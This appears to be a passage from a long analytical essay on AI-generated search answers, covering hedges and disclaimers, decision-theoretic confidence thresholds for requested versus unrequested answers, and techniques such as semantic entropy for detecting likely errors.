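| General warning on all 100 | 54 | 6 |
| Hedge on 15 selected answers | 68 | 6 |

The general warning prevents two false beliefs but also 18 true ones. The selective hedge also prevents two false beliefs but only four true ones, even though it misses half of the wrong answers and appears on twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

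The behaviour Li and Aral recorded gives little reason to expect that a general warning would lead people to check answers. If it did, the warning could still be worthwhile, because someone who doubts a right answer and opens a good source loses only a minute.

However, their experiment measured trust in the whole answer and not accuracy, so it can't show that coloured marks fail to help readers tell right from wrong. A reader who doubted only the orange sentence and trusted the rest as before would rate the answer lower overall, despite using the marks exactly as intended. A better test would ask readers about individual claims, some of them false, and see whether the marks helped.

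Some evidence suggests that people can use a confidence signal well. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment in which displaying a model's confidence score brought people's trust closer to what the model deserved. Unlike a standing disclaimer, such a score can change from case to case. But the experiment involved numerical estimates, and one score is much easier to attach to a single number than to a paragraph containing a dozen claims.

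### Hedges in words

A hedge in words, such as "I'm not sure, but", can attach to a single claim and needs no colour key. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reviews experiments showing that such language can change how much people rely on an AI. Whether this helps depends, as in the example above, on whether the hedges appear on the claims that are wrong. There still seems to be little evidence that hedges make readers of search pages more accurate, and not just more wary.

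Readers also disagree about what a hedge means. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes sentences that five people scored from 0 to 100 for how certain they sounded.

| Sentence | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| "I cannot confirm the specific day, month, and year for that performance." | 25–45 |
| "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021." | 45–65 |
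| "The general consensus is that Cómbita's founding year is 1586." | 60–80 |
| "The first meeting between Luce and Graham happened in South Carolina." | 70–85 |
| "I'm positive that the founding year of Pajarito, Boyacá, is 1853." | 85–95 |

Five people are too few to show how readers in general would interpret these sentences, but their interpretations differed. One person took "if I recall correctly" to mean slightly less than a 50% chance, and another took it to mean about a two-in-three chance. The plain statement about Luce and Graham expresses no level of confidence, yet people gave it 70 or more. If readers generally do this, a system that is 50% sure and writes a plain sentence misleads them.

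Companies may worry that hedging makes their product look weak. However, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) summarises research in which confident human speakers seemed persuasive at first but lost credibility once people found out they were wrong. A search overview may seldom lose credibility this way, because most searchers leave the results page without opening a source and so have little chance of discovering the mistake. A company that cared only about its reputation would therefore have less reason to hedge than a person does.

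### Where companies put their warnings

Google says that its AI Overviews tell people when it is important to seek expert advice. *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory's February 2026 report for the Guardian, found that no disclaimer appeared when people first saw medical advice. According to the text that the Irish Examiner republished, the disclaimer appeared only after they pressed "Show more", below all the additional advice and in a smaller, lighter font. It told people to consult a professional for medical advice or a diagnosis, and that AI responses may include mistakes.

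Google did not deny any of this, but said it was inaccurate to suggest that overviews don't encourage people to seek medical advice, because they often do so in the summary itself "when appropriate".

The earlier audits partly support Google, since overviews reliably gave such advice for possible emergencies but seldom for everyday questions about babies and pregnancy. Advice inside the answer is still more useful than the disclaimer, because it appears where people are reading and can vary with the question.

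Several experts told the Guardian that the disclaimer should be at the top. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human-AI interaction at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said disclaimers interrupt automatic trust and prompt people to think more critically. Tom Bishop of Anthony Nolan, a blood cancer charity, wanted the warning to be the first thing people see, in the same size type as everything else.

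The experts are surely right that more people would see the warning if it appeared above the health overview. Most of the people it is meant for will miss it if they have to press a button and read to the end to find it. It is less certain that seeing it would help, and the experts were giving their judgement, not test results. The same warning above every health overview still wouldn't show readers which ones are wrong, and people may stop noticing it after seeing it many times.

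Warnings are more useful when they are specific to the answer. A patient reading the liver test ranges that Google later removed would have gained little from "AI responses may include mistakes." A warning such as "The normal range depends on your age and sex, so use the one printed on your lab report" would have pointed out what was missing and where to find it. To write such a warning, the system has to identify why its answer might mislead, and it can often then fix the answer too.

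Apple's red warning that a summary may change a headline's meaning has the opposite problem, because it comes too early. People read it during setup, when they can still decline the feature. It can help them make that choice, but it doesn't help them tell which headline to doubt, since the next false one may arrive months later.

Apple's warning at least covers only news and entertainment apps, where errors are more serious. The italics on summaries stay on screen, but they look the same whether the summary is true or false. A reader who doubts a summary can open the original alert and compare, which takes much less effort than judging a page of search results.

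### Does it matter whether the reader asked?

People might treat an answer they requested differently from one that appeared unasked. They might trust it more because they chose to consult an AI, or check it more carefully because asking reminded them that it came from an AI. No study seems to have tested this directly by randomly assigning people to see the same answers either by default or only when they ask.

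The closest evidence comes from experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, with 843 people, those with access to the AI had to ask for its advice. In the next, with 853 others, the advice appeared automatically. The results reported here are for people with no money at stake.

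| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice on request** | | |
| Declined to answer | 32% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 11% |
| **Advice shown automatically** | | |
| Declined to answer | 35% | 1% |
| Answered correctly | 27% | 7% |

In both experiments, people with access to the AI almost never answered "I don't know" and were much less accurate. They were also more confident. In an earlier experiment in the series, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

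Paying people 10 cents for a right answer and charging them 10 cents for a wrong one helped somewhat. With these incentives, 8% of people declined to answer and 16% answered correctly when advice was available on request. When advice appeared automatically, 7% declined and 14% answered correctly. People evidently could resist the advice when they had a reason to, but most of its effect remained.

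Accuracy was slightly lower when the advice appeared unasked, with or without money at stake. This is weak evidence that unrequested advice is worse, because the two experiments used separate groups of people and Marcoccia and colleagues did not compare them directly. The people who had to ask for advice did so for 5.3 of the six questions on average, so they saw almost as much bad advice as the people who were shown it automatically. The experiments therefore provide good evidence about how seeing an AI answer affects people, but very little about whether it matters that they asked for it.

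Hiding an overview behind a button would protect hardly anyone if people pressed it as often as they asked here. They may have asked unusually often because the questions were obscure and there was no list of links to try instead. When money was at stake, they asked less often, for 4.5 questions out of six.

Agarwal and Sen sent the third group in the field experiment to AI Mode whether they wanted it or not, so a product designed for requested answers gave them unrequested ones. Their satisfaction with Google averaged 2.9 out of 5, against 4.0 for the others, and the 2.9 counts only the people who stayed. Many dropped out or installed other extensions to get around the redirect. Part of the problem may have been the lack of choice, since most people who use AI Mode presumably choose to. But AI Mode is also a clumsy way to find a bank's login page, and the experiment can't separate the two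 effects.

Li and Aral thought that only search engines could run experiments on the design of AI answers in real use, and would probably not publish the results. Agarwal and Sen have since run one with a browser extension. The same tool could put AI overviews behind a button for some people and leave them in place for others, which would come close to the missing comparison between answers people request and answers they get automatically.

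## Should a system need more confidence to answer when nobody asked?

Companies have to set confidence thresholds for both requested and unrequested answers, even without an experiment that compares the two. Decision theory can show what each threshold depends on and how much of the disagreement is about measurable facts, but it can't supply the numbers.

### When an answer is worth more than silence

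Give silence a value of zero. Suppose a right answer leaves the reader better off than silence by an amount g, and a wrong answer leaves them worse off by an amount h. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected value of showing it is

p × g − (1 − p) × h.

The system should answer only when this is above zero, which means when

p > h ÷ (g + h).

The confidence threshold depends only on the ratio of h, the harm a wrong answer does, to g, the good a right one does. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%. If h is twice g, it is 67%, and if h is nine times g, it is 90%.

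The rule is much older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best policy for a pattern recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) explains that under this policy, mistakes and rejections each carry a penalty, and the system should reject an input when the expected penalty for classifying it exceeds the penalty for rejecting it.

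The same rule can be written with losses measured from a right answer instead of from silence. If a right answer has a loss of 0 and a mistake has a loss of 1, silence has a loss of g ÷ (g + h), where g is the good a right answer does and h is the harm a wrong one does. When a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the loss from silence is 0.1, so the system should answer only if its chance of error is below 10%.

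Researchers now use the rule to score language models. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a model with a threshold of 85% gains 0.15 points for a right answer, loses 0.85 for a wrong one and gets zero for abstaining. This scoring favors abstaining when the model is unsure, but doesn't help it estimate how likely it is to be right. Stating the penalty in the model's instructions may have little effect on how often it abstains. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a test in which models abstained about equally often whatever penalty they were told to expect. Applying a threshold to their stated confidence afterwards improved the results, so a company is probably better off enforcing the rule outside the model.

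### The same system in two products

In an invented example, one system receives the same 1,000 queries twice, once as searches that could bring up an overview and once as questions to a chatbot. It is equally accurate in both. For the overview, a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses 9, so the threshold for answering is 90% confidence. In the chat, a right answer gains 3 and a wrong one loses 6, so the threshold is 67%.

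| Queries | Chance of being right | Right | Wrong | Value of answering, overview | Value of answering, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 98% | 588 | 12 | +480 | +1,692 |
| 300 | 85% | 255 | 45 | −150 | +495 |
| 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 | −300 | −60 |
| All 1,000 | 90.3% | 903 | 97 | +30 | +2,127 |

The overview should answer only the first group, for a value of 480. The chatbot should answer the first two, for a value of 2,187. The drafts for the 300 queries in the middle group are equally likely to be right in both products, but they are worth showing only in the chatbot.

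Answering every query would reduce the value from 480 to 30, even though the system is right 90.3% of the time, just above the overview's 90% threshold. A company that looked only at average accuracy would miss the losses on the hard queries, because the easy queries raise the average. An average such as the 91% that Oumi measured on trivia questions therefore can't show that overviews are worth having on all the searches where they appear.

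The rule also depends on an accurate estimate of p. If the system wrongly estimated a 92% chance of being right on the middle group, it would answer those queries too, and the overview's value would fall to 330.

### Putting numbers on gain and loss

The example assumes that someone knows g and h, but they are hard to set in practice because it isn't obvious how many saved minutes are worth one missed hospital appointment. Franc and colleagues describe two ways to avoid assigning a value to silence directly. A company can fix the highest error rate it will accept and answer as many queries as possible within it, or it can fix the share of queries it answers and make as few errors as possible. They prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of policy as Chow's, in which the system ranks queries by expected loss and answers those below a cut-off.

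An error target is easier to explain to the public than a ratio of harms, but it can let through answers that do more harm than good, because it limits the average error rate and not, as the threshold does, the risk of each answer. Suppose the company in the example promises that no more than 5% of its overviews will be wrong. It could keep that promise by answering all 600 easy queries and 180 of the 300 in the middle, chosen at random, with 39 errors among 780 answers. Each of those 180 answers has a 15% chance of being wrong, and together they reduce the overview's value by 90.

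Comparing errors is easier than estimating the harm from each one separately. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models choose, from four queries at a time, the ones where a failure would have the most and least serious consequences. They used these choices to calculate how harmful an error would be for each of 15,000 queries, and compared some of the models' judgements with human ones. A search company could use this method to identify its most serious errors. It would still have to decide how the harm from an error compares with the benefit of a right answer, since the comparisons only rank the errors.

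### What changes when nobody asked

The best reason to require more confidence for an unrequested answer is that the user gains less from it. A searcher who gets no overview still has the links, but a chatbot user who gets no reply has to start again elsewhere. Google also seems to measure the gain against the ordinary results, since it aims to show overviews only where they add something to those results. People whose overviews were removed for two weeks were just as satisfied with Google as people who kept them, so the average benefit may well be small.

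In the example, the smaller gain accounts for most of the difference between the two products. Reducing g from 3 to 1 raises the chatbot's threshold from 67% to 86% even if the harm from errors, h, stays at 6. Increasing h alone from 6 to 9 would raise it only to 75%. Unrequested answers can therefore need a higher threshold even when their errors are no more harmful.

The evidence that errors are worse in unrequested answers is much weaker. People open fewer links when they see an overview, but Agarwal and Sen found that people redirected to AI Mode clicked through to outside websites even less, 0.36 times per search compared with 0.52 for ordinary Google. Those people hadn't chosen AI Mode and many dropped out, so this isn't a fair test of how chatbot users behave, but it gives no reason to think that people check requested answers more carefully. An overview also sits above other results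 that may contradict it, while a chatbot's answer usually appears alone.

There is slightly better evidence that some readers mistake an overview for the search engine's own verdict. People trust a text less once they learn it came from an AI rather than ordinary search, so a searcher who doesn't notice the AI label probably trusts a wrong overview more than a chatbot user would trust the same words. This difference should shrink as people get used to overviews.

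Another argument, well developed in medicine, is that the reader of an unrequested answer did not choose the risk. Kwee, Yakar and colleagues (2023), in *Can we revolutionize diagnostic imaging by keeping Pandora's box closed?*, quote the screening researchers Cochrane and Holland, who held that treating patients who ask for help differs ethically from screening people who haven't. In their view, a doctor whom a patient consults does the best they can with what medicine knows, but a doctor who initiates screening should have "conclusive evidence" that it can change the course of the disease for a significant proportion of those screened. *Towards responsible ctDNA-based multi-cancer screening*, an article about blood tests that look for tumour DNA, similarly argues that tests require strong evidence of benefit when health professionals initiate them.

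Kwee and colleagues apply the idea to incidental findings, which are things a scan reveals that nobody was looking for. They describe a 72-year-old woman whose chest scan, done because of respiratory symptoms, showed an unexplained spot on her liver. Doctors took two tissue samples, did another type of scan and then did four more MRI scans. After three years without any change, they concluded that the spot was harmless. The finding was accurate, but it did her more harm than good.

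An incidental finding is a closer match for an AI Overview than screening is, because the patient came for one thing and received another as well. But the medical principle combines two arguments. The first is that people without symptoms have less to gain from a test, which the formula already covers through g. The second is that doctors bear more responsibility for harm they initiate, which would justify counting an error as worse than the reader's actual loss. Adding some weight for this seems reasonable, since Google decides where overviews appear and gives readers no setting to turn them off. That extra weight is a moral judgement, though, and an error about warfarin makes people equally ill whether or not they asked. Kwee and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of patients want to know about every incidental finding.

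### Whether the reader wanted an answer at all

An unrequested answer can be correct and still be unwelcome because of its timing. In a trial described in *Oops, Not Now* (2026), four of the ten players complained that an AI helper in a game interrupted them. One said it "was telling me the answer before I asked it". Players rarely objected to what the helper told them, and several valued its explanations when they asked for them. Ten players are too few to establish how common this reaction is.

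The formula can include this. Let w be the probability that the person wants an AI answer, and let c be the small cost of having one in the way when they don't. If people who don't want the answer skip it, the threshold becomes

p > (h + c × (1 − w) ÷ w) ÷ (g + h).

In the overview example, suppose the penalty for an unwanted answer is 0.2. If half of searchers want an answer, the confidence threshold rises only from 90% to 92%. If one in five does, it rises to 98%, and if one in ten does, even an answer that is certain to be correct isn't worth showing. This is a good reason to leave overviews off searches for a bank's login page, where almost nobody wants a summary.

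Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built a similar rule into an assistant that watches people code, write and do everyday tasks. It intervenes only if the person is likely enough to accept its help:

chance of acceptance ≥ cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + chance that help is needed × cost of missing it).

If a false alarm and a missed chance to help are equally bad, the assistant needs 50% confidence to intervene when the person certainly needs help, and 80% when there is only a one-in-four chance that they do. In tests, about 23% of the assistant's interventions were false alarms, compared with 52% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that had no such rule.

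But when Fu and colleagues tested thresholds without the rest of their system, a fixed threshold of 50% produced fewer false alarms and caught more of the cases where help was wanted than one that varied with estimated need. They attribute this to poor calibration of the estimates. A company that can't reliably estimate who wants an answer may do better with a fixed threshold.

Optimising for acceptance is also risky, because people accept wrong answers too. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) warns against treating acceptance, trust or engagement as rewards to maximise. A system should separately estimate how likely someone is to want an answer and how likely the answer is to be right, and use both estimates to decide whether to speak.

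### The case for an equal or lower threshold

A question typed into a search box is a request for an answer. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) gives the example "How do I clean a pizza stone?" Someone who types that almost certainly wants to know how, and three accurate sentences would probably help them more than ten links. In the formula, w is close to 1 and g may be nearly as large as in a chat.

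A stronger objection is that an overview should be judged against what people would read instead. Suppose readers believe whatever they read, and only the accuracy of their final belief matters. An overview then does more good than harm whenever it is more likely to be right than the page they would otherwise rely on. If links alone would lead 70% of searchers to the right answer, an overview with an 80% chance of being right is an improvement, even though it misleads one reader in five.

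The formula gives the same result. When most people would have found the right answer anyway, a correct overview helps little and a wrong one does a lot of harm, so h is large compared with g. When most people would have been misled anyway, the reverse is true. Under these assumptions, the threshold is the accuracy people would reach without the overview, or a little less if the overview saves them time. A 90% threshold therefore makes sense only if people with only links would be right 90% of the time. In the experiment with a deliberately false overview, only about two-thirds of people who saw links alone answered the medical questions correctly. If ordinary searches are like that, a 90% threshold would withhold many answers that would have left people better informed.

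One reply is that someone who opens two pages that disagree may end up unsure, which is much safer than being wrong about a drug. The experiment also used only three questions, and the search results leaned towards the wrong answer on two of them. Finally, an overview draws on web pages, so in a data void, where the available pages are bad, the overview is less likely to be right as well. The threshold may be lower there, but the system is also less likely to reach it.

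Even so, this objection can't be dismissed without better data. Nobody seems to have compared how often people reach the right answer with and without Google's overview on the same real searches. That comparison would help more in setting the threshold than another audit of overviews alone.

Silence also has costs of its own, and Lei and colleagues include them in their version of the rule. They give a right answer a value of 1, subtract L for a wrong one and subtract C for refusing a question that the system could have answered. The threshold is then

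(L − C) ÷ (1 + L).

With L at 9, the system needs 90% confidence to answer if refusing carries no penalty, and 70% if the penalty is 2, the value Lei and colleagues mainly use. They justify this penalty by pointing out that people who get a refusal may turn to customer support or another system. A penalty of 2 makes sense for a chatbot but is too high for most searches, where people already have the links. It could be about right for someone who needs help in a hurry or struggles to read long web pages.

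People differ in how well they tolerate an AI that doesn't answer. In *Learning from AVA* (2026), users of an AI tool for policy research mostly welcomed "I do not know" as a response in high-stakes work, but one said, "I don't want the choice being no answer." These users had opened the assistant on purpose, and a refusal left them without the information they had come for.

When a system sometimes abstains, the people who need help most may also lose confidence in the answers it does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. One group got advice on every decision, while the other had an adviser that sometimes abstained and knew that it was selective. The advice was equally good in both groups. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about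 finance accepted more advice from the selective adviser, while people who didn't tended to accept less.

This suggests that a threshold can affect experts and beginners differently even when the answers are the same. The finding doesn't apply directly to search, because the adviser abstained at random, not when it was likely to be wrong, and Google doesn't tell people when it withholds an overview.

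The stakes usually matter more than whether anyone asked. In the next table, which uses invented values, a correct answer gains 2 if someone asked for it and 1 if nobody did. A wrong answer loses 2 if it is about a film's running time and 98 if it is about a dose of warfarin. Each cell gives the highest chance of error at which the system should still answer.

| | Requested | Unrequested |
|---|---|---|
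| Running time of a film | 50% | 33% |
| Dose of warfarin | 2% | 1% |

In this example, the absence of a request cuts the acceptable chance of error by a third for the film and by about half for the drug, but switching from the film to the drug divides it by at least 25. A company would make far better decisions if it set its confidence threshold by the subject of the question alone than if it only set a stricter threshold for its overviews than for its chatbot.

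Lei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared models. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the questions that had an answer, against 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, but scored lower when they weighted errors by their consequences. It did better than Gemini in subjects where mistakes had minor consequences, but lost more where the consequences were serious. It also answered more of the questions it should have refused.

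### Where the threshold should differ

The arguments support a higher threshold for most unrequested answers, mainly because a reader who didn't ask loses less when the system stays silent. They don't support raising it by the same amount for every answer. When someone types a clear question about a low-risk subject and the links would take a long time to read, the threshold should be close to the chatbot's. The two thresholds should also be about the same for accusations against a named person, since most of the harm falls on that person, who isn't in the conversation.

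An overview can reasonably have a lower confidence threshold than a chatbot in some cases. A person who tells a chatbot their symptoms, age and medicines probably intends to act on the reply, and no list of other sources appears beneath it. A wrong reply could therefore do more harm than a wrong general overview about the same drug. An overview may also be worth showing at lower confidence if the best source is on the second page of results and most people would stop at a poor one on the first.

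A confidence threshold applies only to people who haven't refused AI answers. *Proactive Service Agents* argues that a large enough benefit can't justify overriding permission. If someone has turned off AI answers, the system shouldn't show one even if it has a 99.9% chance of being right.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

A system that is unsure whether to act or stay silent can ask the user. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read incoming emails and helped people schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if the probability was high, asked the user if it was intermediate, and did nothing if it was low.

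Horvitz compared the value of doing nothing, asking, and acting when the user wanted help and when they didn't. Asking is usually less useful than acting when someone wants help, because they have to reply first, but it is less annoying when they don't want help. This produces two thresholds for the system's confidence that the user wants help. The system does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one. Both thresholds depend on the situation. The threshold for acting is higher when the user is concentrating on another task, because interrupting them does more harm. It is lower when the screen is larger, because an unwanted window covers less of what they are doing, and when they are in a hurry, because missing out on help does more harm.

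The same method works when the uncertainty is about whether an answer is right. In the overview example, suppose Google could offer the answer behind a button, and write it only for people who press. Some people wouldn't bother, and those who did might read it more carefully. Suppose a right answer is then worth 0.6 instead of 1, and a wrong one costs 2.4 instead of 9. The best choices are:

- below 80%, show only the links;
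- from 80% to 94%, offer the answer;
- above 94%, show it in full.

The system would now offer answers to the 300 queries in the middle group, where it is right 85% of the time. That adds 45 to the overview's value, for a total of 525. The threshold for showing a full answer also rises from 90% to 94%, because an answer that was barely worth showing is better put behind a button.

The middle option, like a hedge, is useful only if it reduces the harm from wrong answers by a larger proportion than it reduces the benefit of right ones. A button that halved the number of people who read the answer would halve both, so it would never be the best choice. A full answer would be better when confidence is above 90%, and silence would be better below that.

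A button may not pass this test. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that friction such as an extra click can reduce people's reliance on AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that, in one-off decisions, withholding a recommendation or making people commit to their own judgement before seeing it has reduced over-reliance more reliably than explanations have. But it also cites a study in which three measures of this kind failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk of psychiatric violence. The people who had to request AI advice about obscure film details did so on most questions, so a button may not deter many readers.

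Horvitz also proposed that a system should prefer "doing less" correctly when its confidence is low, an idea that may be more useful for search. When LookOut couldn't identify which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user choose. A partial answer works the same way. By including only the parts in which the system has high confidence, it can keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the harm.

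Newer systems have kept this range of choices. *PASK* (2026) describes an assistant that chooses at each step between silence, a quick explanation and full assistance. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026) lists more options, such as continuing to observe or taking an action the user can reverse. It also argues that the right choice depends on why the system is uncertain and whether further interaction would help. Asking a searcher for their age can settle which range applies to them, but not whether a source is reliable.

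### A notification, a health search and a chat

A one-line notification summary offers little benefit, because reading six messages about dinner takes a few seconds and the originals are still on the phone. If a correct summary provides 0.2 units of benefit and a wrong one does 4 units of harm, the system needs to be about 95% confident before showing it. The harm can be much larger if one of the messages is about a relative's test results, and the system may not be able to detect that until it has processed the messages.

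Asking the owner first is a poor middle option here, because a prompt about whether to summarise six messages interrupts as much as the messages do. The phone can instead show the latest message word for word and note that there are five more. LookOut's designers found that people took longer to accept help after a long email than after a short one, so they programmed it to wait accordingly. A phone could leave messages alone when they arrive and offer a summary when the owner opens a conversation with 80 unread ones, because the summary is more useful then and the owner is ready to read.

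For a health search, the threshold should depend first on the harm an error could do. A search for what a liver function test measures can get a full answer at moderate confidence. A search about combining two drugs needs very high confidence, below which the system could quote a medicines agency or show only the links. The system needs very little confidence to tell someone to get help in a possible emergency, because an unnecessary call to a doctor does far less harm than a missed emergency.

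When someone searches for a normal range, the system can explain what the range depends on and add a box for entering age and sex. Anyone who fills it in has asked for an answer and given the system the facts it lacked. Everyone else still has the explanation and the links.

In a chat, the person is already typing, so answering a clarifying question takes little extra effort. A chatbot should therefore ask across a wide range of confidence levels, as long as the person knows the missing information, because otherwise more questions only delay a refusal.

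A chatbot whose confidence falls below its lower threshold should still say something useful. One user of the policy research tool suggested that when the tool found only related material, it should use that material to help people ask a more specific question. A chatbot could also name the part of the question it couldn't answer and say who could, such as the laboratory that issued the test result.

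## How can a system tell that its answer is likely to be wrong?

A system has to estimate the probability that its answer is right from indirect signs, such as whether a second attempt gives the same answer, because it can't observe whether the answer is right. A confidence threshold works only as well as that estimate.

### Dropping the least confident answers

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied what they called the risk-coverage trade-off, in which a system makes fewer errors by answering fewer questions. Researchers plot it as a curve by testing the system on questions with known answers, ranking its answers by confidence, removing the least confident ones step by step, and recording the error rate among the rest after each step.

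Suppose a system answers ten questions and gets three wrong. The table shows the error rate for three possible confidence signals.

| Answers kept | Perfect ranking | Good signal | Poor signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 8 | 13% | 13% | 25% |
| 7 | 0% | 14% | 29% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

With the poor signal, the system gives up half its answers and still makes a mistake in one of the five it keeps.

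Some signals can predict errors much better than others. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) compared two on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each signal, the system classified only the 60% of images with the highest confidence. It got 10% wrong when confidence was measured by the highest probability it gave any label, and more than 20% wrong when confidence was measured by how little its output varied as parts of the network were randomly switched off.

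A system that must guarantee zero errors can be forced to reject every input. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that this happens in some worst cases even for simple classifiers that separate two categories with a straight line.

### Ranking and calibration

A confidence signal can be well calibrated and still not help in choosing which answers to show. Suppose two systems each answer ten questions and get seven right. System A gives every answer 70% confidence, which matches its accuracy but doesn't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. System B gives its seven right answers 99% and its three wrong ones 95%, so it is overconfident, but a cutoff between those two values would remove only the wrong answers.

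System A is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. System B is badly overconfident. A 90% threshold would let through all three of its errors, but a 97% threshold would remove them without losing any right answers.

System B's problem is much easier to fix, because its makers can rescale its scores. A common method, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) divided the scores of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, by 4.1. Its confidence then differed from its accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average.

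Rescaling does little for System A. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) show that rescaling rarely changes the order of the answers, so it barely moves the risk-coverage curve. Improving the order requires new information, for example from richer features or from several models.

A search company needs good ranking to separate right answers from wrong ones, as well as the calibration that a cost-based threshold relies on.

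Researchers often use a score called AUROC to compare how well signals rank answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer. This confidence signal takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates the token probabilities anyway.

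The main weakness of token probabilities is that they measure confidence in the wording as well as in the facts. A model writing about leftover rice may split its probability between "keeps for four days" and "lasts four days", which lowers the score of either sentence even if the model would almost always answer four days. Longer answers also score lower, because the score is the product of the token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 95%, a 20-token answer scores 36% and a 100-token answer 0.6%.

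Token probabilities are most useful when the answer is a single token, as in a multiple-choice test. Researchers have partial fixes for longer answers. Some methods average the probabilities over the answer's length, and others give more weight to the tokens that carry its meaning. But an AI Overview typically makes about 13 claims, and a single score for the whole text won't show which of them are doubtful.

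### Stated confidence

A system can also prompt the model to rate its confidence in an answer. This works with any chatbot, even when the developer doesn't reveal token probabilities, and the model can give a separate score for each claim.

The confidence that models state is often much too high. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89%, but its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 50 percentage points. GPT-5 nano stated an average confidence of only 51%, but its average gap was nearly as large. A very hard test makes overconfidence look worse than it would on everyday searches, and newer models may do better. Still, a company should check a model's stated confidence against its results on similar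 questions before using a stated 90% as a probability.

Kumaran and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities in four models and found that token probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two signals were only weakly correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4), and each helped predict when a model would decline to answer. Combining them might therefore also catch more errors, but the study focused on predicting abstention.

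### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model invents a detail, it may well invent a different one next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measure that compares meanings instead of wording. The system:

1. generates several answers to the same question, with some randomness;
2. groups answers that mean the same thing, using a model that tests whether each implies the other;
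3. calculates how spread out the answers are across the groups.

The spread is the semantic entropy, −Σ p × ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers. If ten answers about rice all mean "four days", the entropy is 0. If eight mean "four days" and two mean "a week", it is 0.50. If they split four, three and three among three different answers, it is 1.09, and the system should probably stay silent. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than token-level measures.

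Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so it misses mistakes that a model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for such mistakes by generating 15 extra answers to each question and picking out the errors where every answer had the same meaning.

Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the errors varied between attempts, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when the model repeated the same error. Scores below 0.5 can occur because a model sometimes varies its right answers, which makes an error it always repeats look more certain. Token probabilities and asking the model to judge its own answer also worked less well on repeated errors, but their scores fell less.

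In model families ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one attempt to the next, but about as many errors that repeated, or slightly more. If that also holds for the models behind today's overviews, checking whether a model's answers agree will miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

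A second model can help detect errors, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect errors from the first model's internal activity. When they added a classifier that used a second model's internal activity as it processed the same answer, AUROC on repeated errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

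Agreement between drafts is also hard to measure for an overview. Two good drafts on the same topic can include different facts, so a system would have to compare them claim by claim and treat only contradictions as a warning.

### How retrieved pages distort confidence

Most research on these signals uses models that answer from memory, but an overview is written from web pages. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) found in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* that adding a page makes a model look more certain even if the page is irrelevant.

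One measure of uncertainty roughly counts the different meanings among ten answers to the same question. For Mistral, a small open model, it averaged 4.18 without a retrieved page and 1.08 with either a page that contained the answer or a deliberately irrelevant one. The irrelevant page made the model appear more certain without improving its accuracy. Similarly, when Llama 2 gave the same wrong answer before and after receiving retrieved pages, most measures showed it as more certain the second time.

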